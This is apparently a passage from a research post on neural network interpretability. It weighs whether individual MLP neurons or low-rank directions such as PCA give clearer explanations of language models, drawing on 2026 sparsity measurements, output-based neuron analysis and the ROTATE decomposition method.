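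These scores can't be compared with the 2023 scores for PCA directions in Pythia, because GPT-4 wrote the explanations of those directions from a few passages, without running any experiments. The same agents might describe PCA directions much better too.

### How sparse are the neurons?

Tigges and colleagues also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If weak activations matter little, a neuron that is clear only at its extremes may still be clear where it has most of its influence. That weakens the objection that tests based on top-activating inputs ignore weaker activations, though the point applies to directions as well as neurons.

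inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took a closer look at this figure. The original test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but it left the shared expert, which runs on every token, untouched. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. It could stay within the same 2.9% limit with 12% if one ranked all of its neurons together.

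inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within that limit. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons still rose, because the models grew faster than the share fell:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
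|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These totals are consistent with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, which reproduce one grammatical choice, because preserving everything the model might predict takes far more neurons. But with totals this large, readable neurons alone would not give a short explanation of what a model does on a token. A short explanation is one attraction of a low-rank list.

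Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A router sends each token to certain experts, so an expert's neurons receive only a selected part of the text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The group has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where a token's identity affects its routing much less. A fair comparison would compute the PCA directions from the same sorted tokens.

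### Judging a neuron by what it writes

A neuron may respond to many kinds of input, but it can only add a multiple of one vector, $w_i$, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by this output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, but its output promotes "John" in both cases. An automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

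This neuron also shows how gating can mislead researchers. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the model always subtracts $w_i$, and the reversed vector, $-w_i$, promotes "John". A researcher who looked at the words $w_i$ promotes would misinterpret the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is strong evidence that a neuron's contribution in a given case is usually coherent, but weaker evidence that the neuron has one meaning overall. A neuron that writes one concept with positive activations and a different one with negative activations would pass their test, because it never writes both at once. Counting "John" as one concept is also a fairly generous choice, much like the ones Nanda objected to, because the word has two unrelated referents here.

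We can judge a low-rank direction $v$ by the same standard, using its output $W_{\text{out}}v$. If $v$ gives equal weight to the "John" neuron and to one that promotes "Paris", the output promotes both, whereas if its neurons all promote names from the Bible, the output has a single theme. Judging by output therefore penalises directions that combine unrelated neurons. It would be a useful test of PCA, which combines neurons whose activations vary together, regardless of their outputs.

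Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. In a test of factual knowledge, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. This supports interpreting individual neurons, but also suggests that it takes a group of neurons to represent a complete fact.

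In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both their inputs and outputs, without training anything new. These neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The most useful neurons are presumably clearer than average, so these results show that a layer contains some good neurons but leave open whether a typical neuron is good.

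### Splitting a neuron into parts

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, from April 2026, starts from the opposite view, that most neurons mix several concepts. Its method, ROTATE, runs no text through the model. For each of a neuron's weight vectors $w$, it searches for a vector $v$ that maximises

$$\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\big) + \cos(v, w)$$

Here $U$ is the matrix that turns a vector in the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest have scores near zero. The cosine term keeps $v$ close to the original neuron.

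If a vector gives ten tokens about law a score of 1 and the other 9,990 tokens in the vocabulary a score of 0, the kurtosis of its scores is about 998. If it also gives ten tokens about cooking a score of 1, the kurtosis drops to about 498. Maximising kurtosis therefore separates the two groups. After finding one high-kurtosis vector, called a "vocabulary channel", ROTATE hides the tokens that contributed most to it and searches again, up to 50 times for each weight vector.

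There is some evidence that kurtosis tracks meaning. Earlier work identified neurons that strongly promote a single concept in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Their median kurtosis was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* tested the channels by having a language model describe each one, then write examples that fit the description and examples that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more to the fitting examples. ROTATE did best in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where 71% of its channels passed. In another layer of Llama and two of Gemma-2-2B-it, 46–58% passed, compared with 33–46% of matched sparse autoencoder features and 17–24% for a random baseline. A separate measure tested how much of a neuron's activation range the descriptions explain. ROTATE scored 0.49–0.60,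 the autoencoder features 0.36–0.49, and chance 0.20.

The causal results are more direct evidence that a neuron can have several parts. Removing one channel from a neuron's weights suppressed its response to the matching inputs, or its promotion of the matching concept, but left its other functions intact.

But the parts ROTATE separates may still be related. Kurtosis also rises when ROTATE splits ten words for boats from ten words for voyages, or "Monday" from "Tuesday", so the number of channels is a poor measure of how many meanings a neuron has. The *Titanic* neuron could have separate channels for the ship, for other voyages and for steam engines. ROTATE would then find three parts where Cammarata finds one main function with offshoots, and the two descriptions might still match on every input that activates the neuron.

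Both lines of work also indicate that earlier descriptions, which gave a short label to a neuron's top-activating inputs, left out much of what the neuron does, whether one thinks of the rest as offshoots or as separate meanings. When the researchers combined the descriptions of a neuron's channels into one, the combined description won head-to-head comparisons two to three times as often as descriptions based on top-activating inputs.

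ROTATE moves away from a low-rank description. With 50 channels for each of Llama's 14,336 neurons, a layer would have over 700,000 channels for a single set of weights, while Shafran and colleagues' SNMF used 100 directions. If neurons are too coarse, combining them into fewer units seems unlikely to isolate individual concepts, though it may still reveal broad ones.

### Would readable neurons make low-rank directions worse?

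Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, PCA directions wouldn't necessarily be less readable. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, each of which activates at strength 1 on a separate 0.1% of tokens, so no two are ever active together. One neuron per token describes this layer perfectly. PCA does very badly because all the neurons have the same variance. Its first 100 directions explain only about 10% of the total variance, and each is an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

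The neurons could instead form 20 groups of 50, where all the neurons in a group activate together on one topic, and the topics occur independently and with different frequencies. Each neuron still has a single meaning, but PCA now returns one direction per topic, and those 20 directions explain all of the variance. They are exactly as consistent as the neurons, and there are 20 directions to interpret instead of 1,000 neurons.

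How well PCA does depends on how much the neurons' activations overlap. We can't predict this from the share of readable neurons, which is 100% in both layers. We can't predict it from sparsity either, because a layer that uses 8% of its neurons on each token could use much the same groups repeatedly or a different selection every time. A short list of directions could describe the layer well only if it used much the same groups.

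Cammarata's argument against superposition also leaves the question open. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and in that case better directions may exist. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in AlexNet, principal components of the activations gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet is convolutional, so the result may not hold in transformer MLP layers, but it shows that PCA can outperform neurons in a network where many neurons match recognisable concepts.

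The 2026 audits limit how large an advantage low-rank directions could have. If 90% of neuron poles have one main meaning, PCA directions can beat them by at most 10 percentage points on the same measure. For GPT-2 XL, where the figure is 70%, the limit is 30 points. Under the 2023 measure, which 1.7% of neurons passed, the lead could have been about 98 points.
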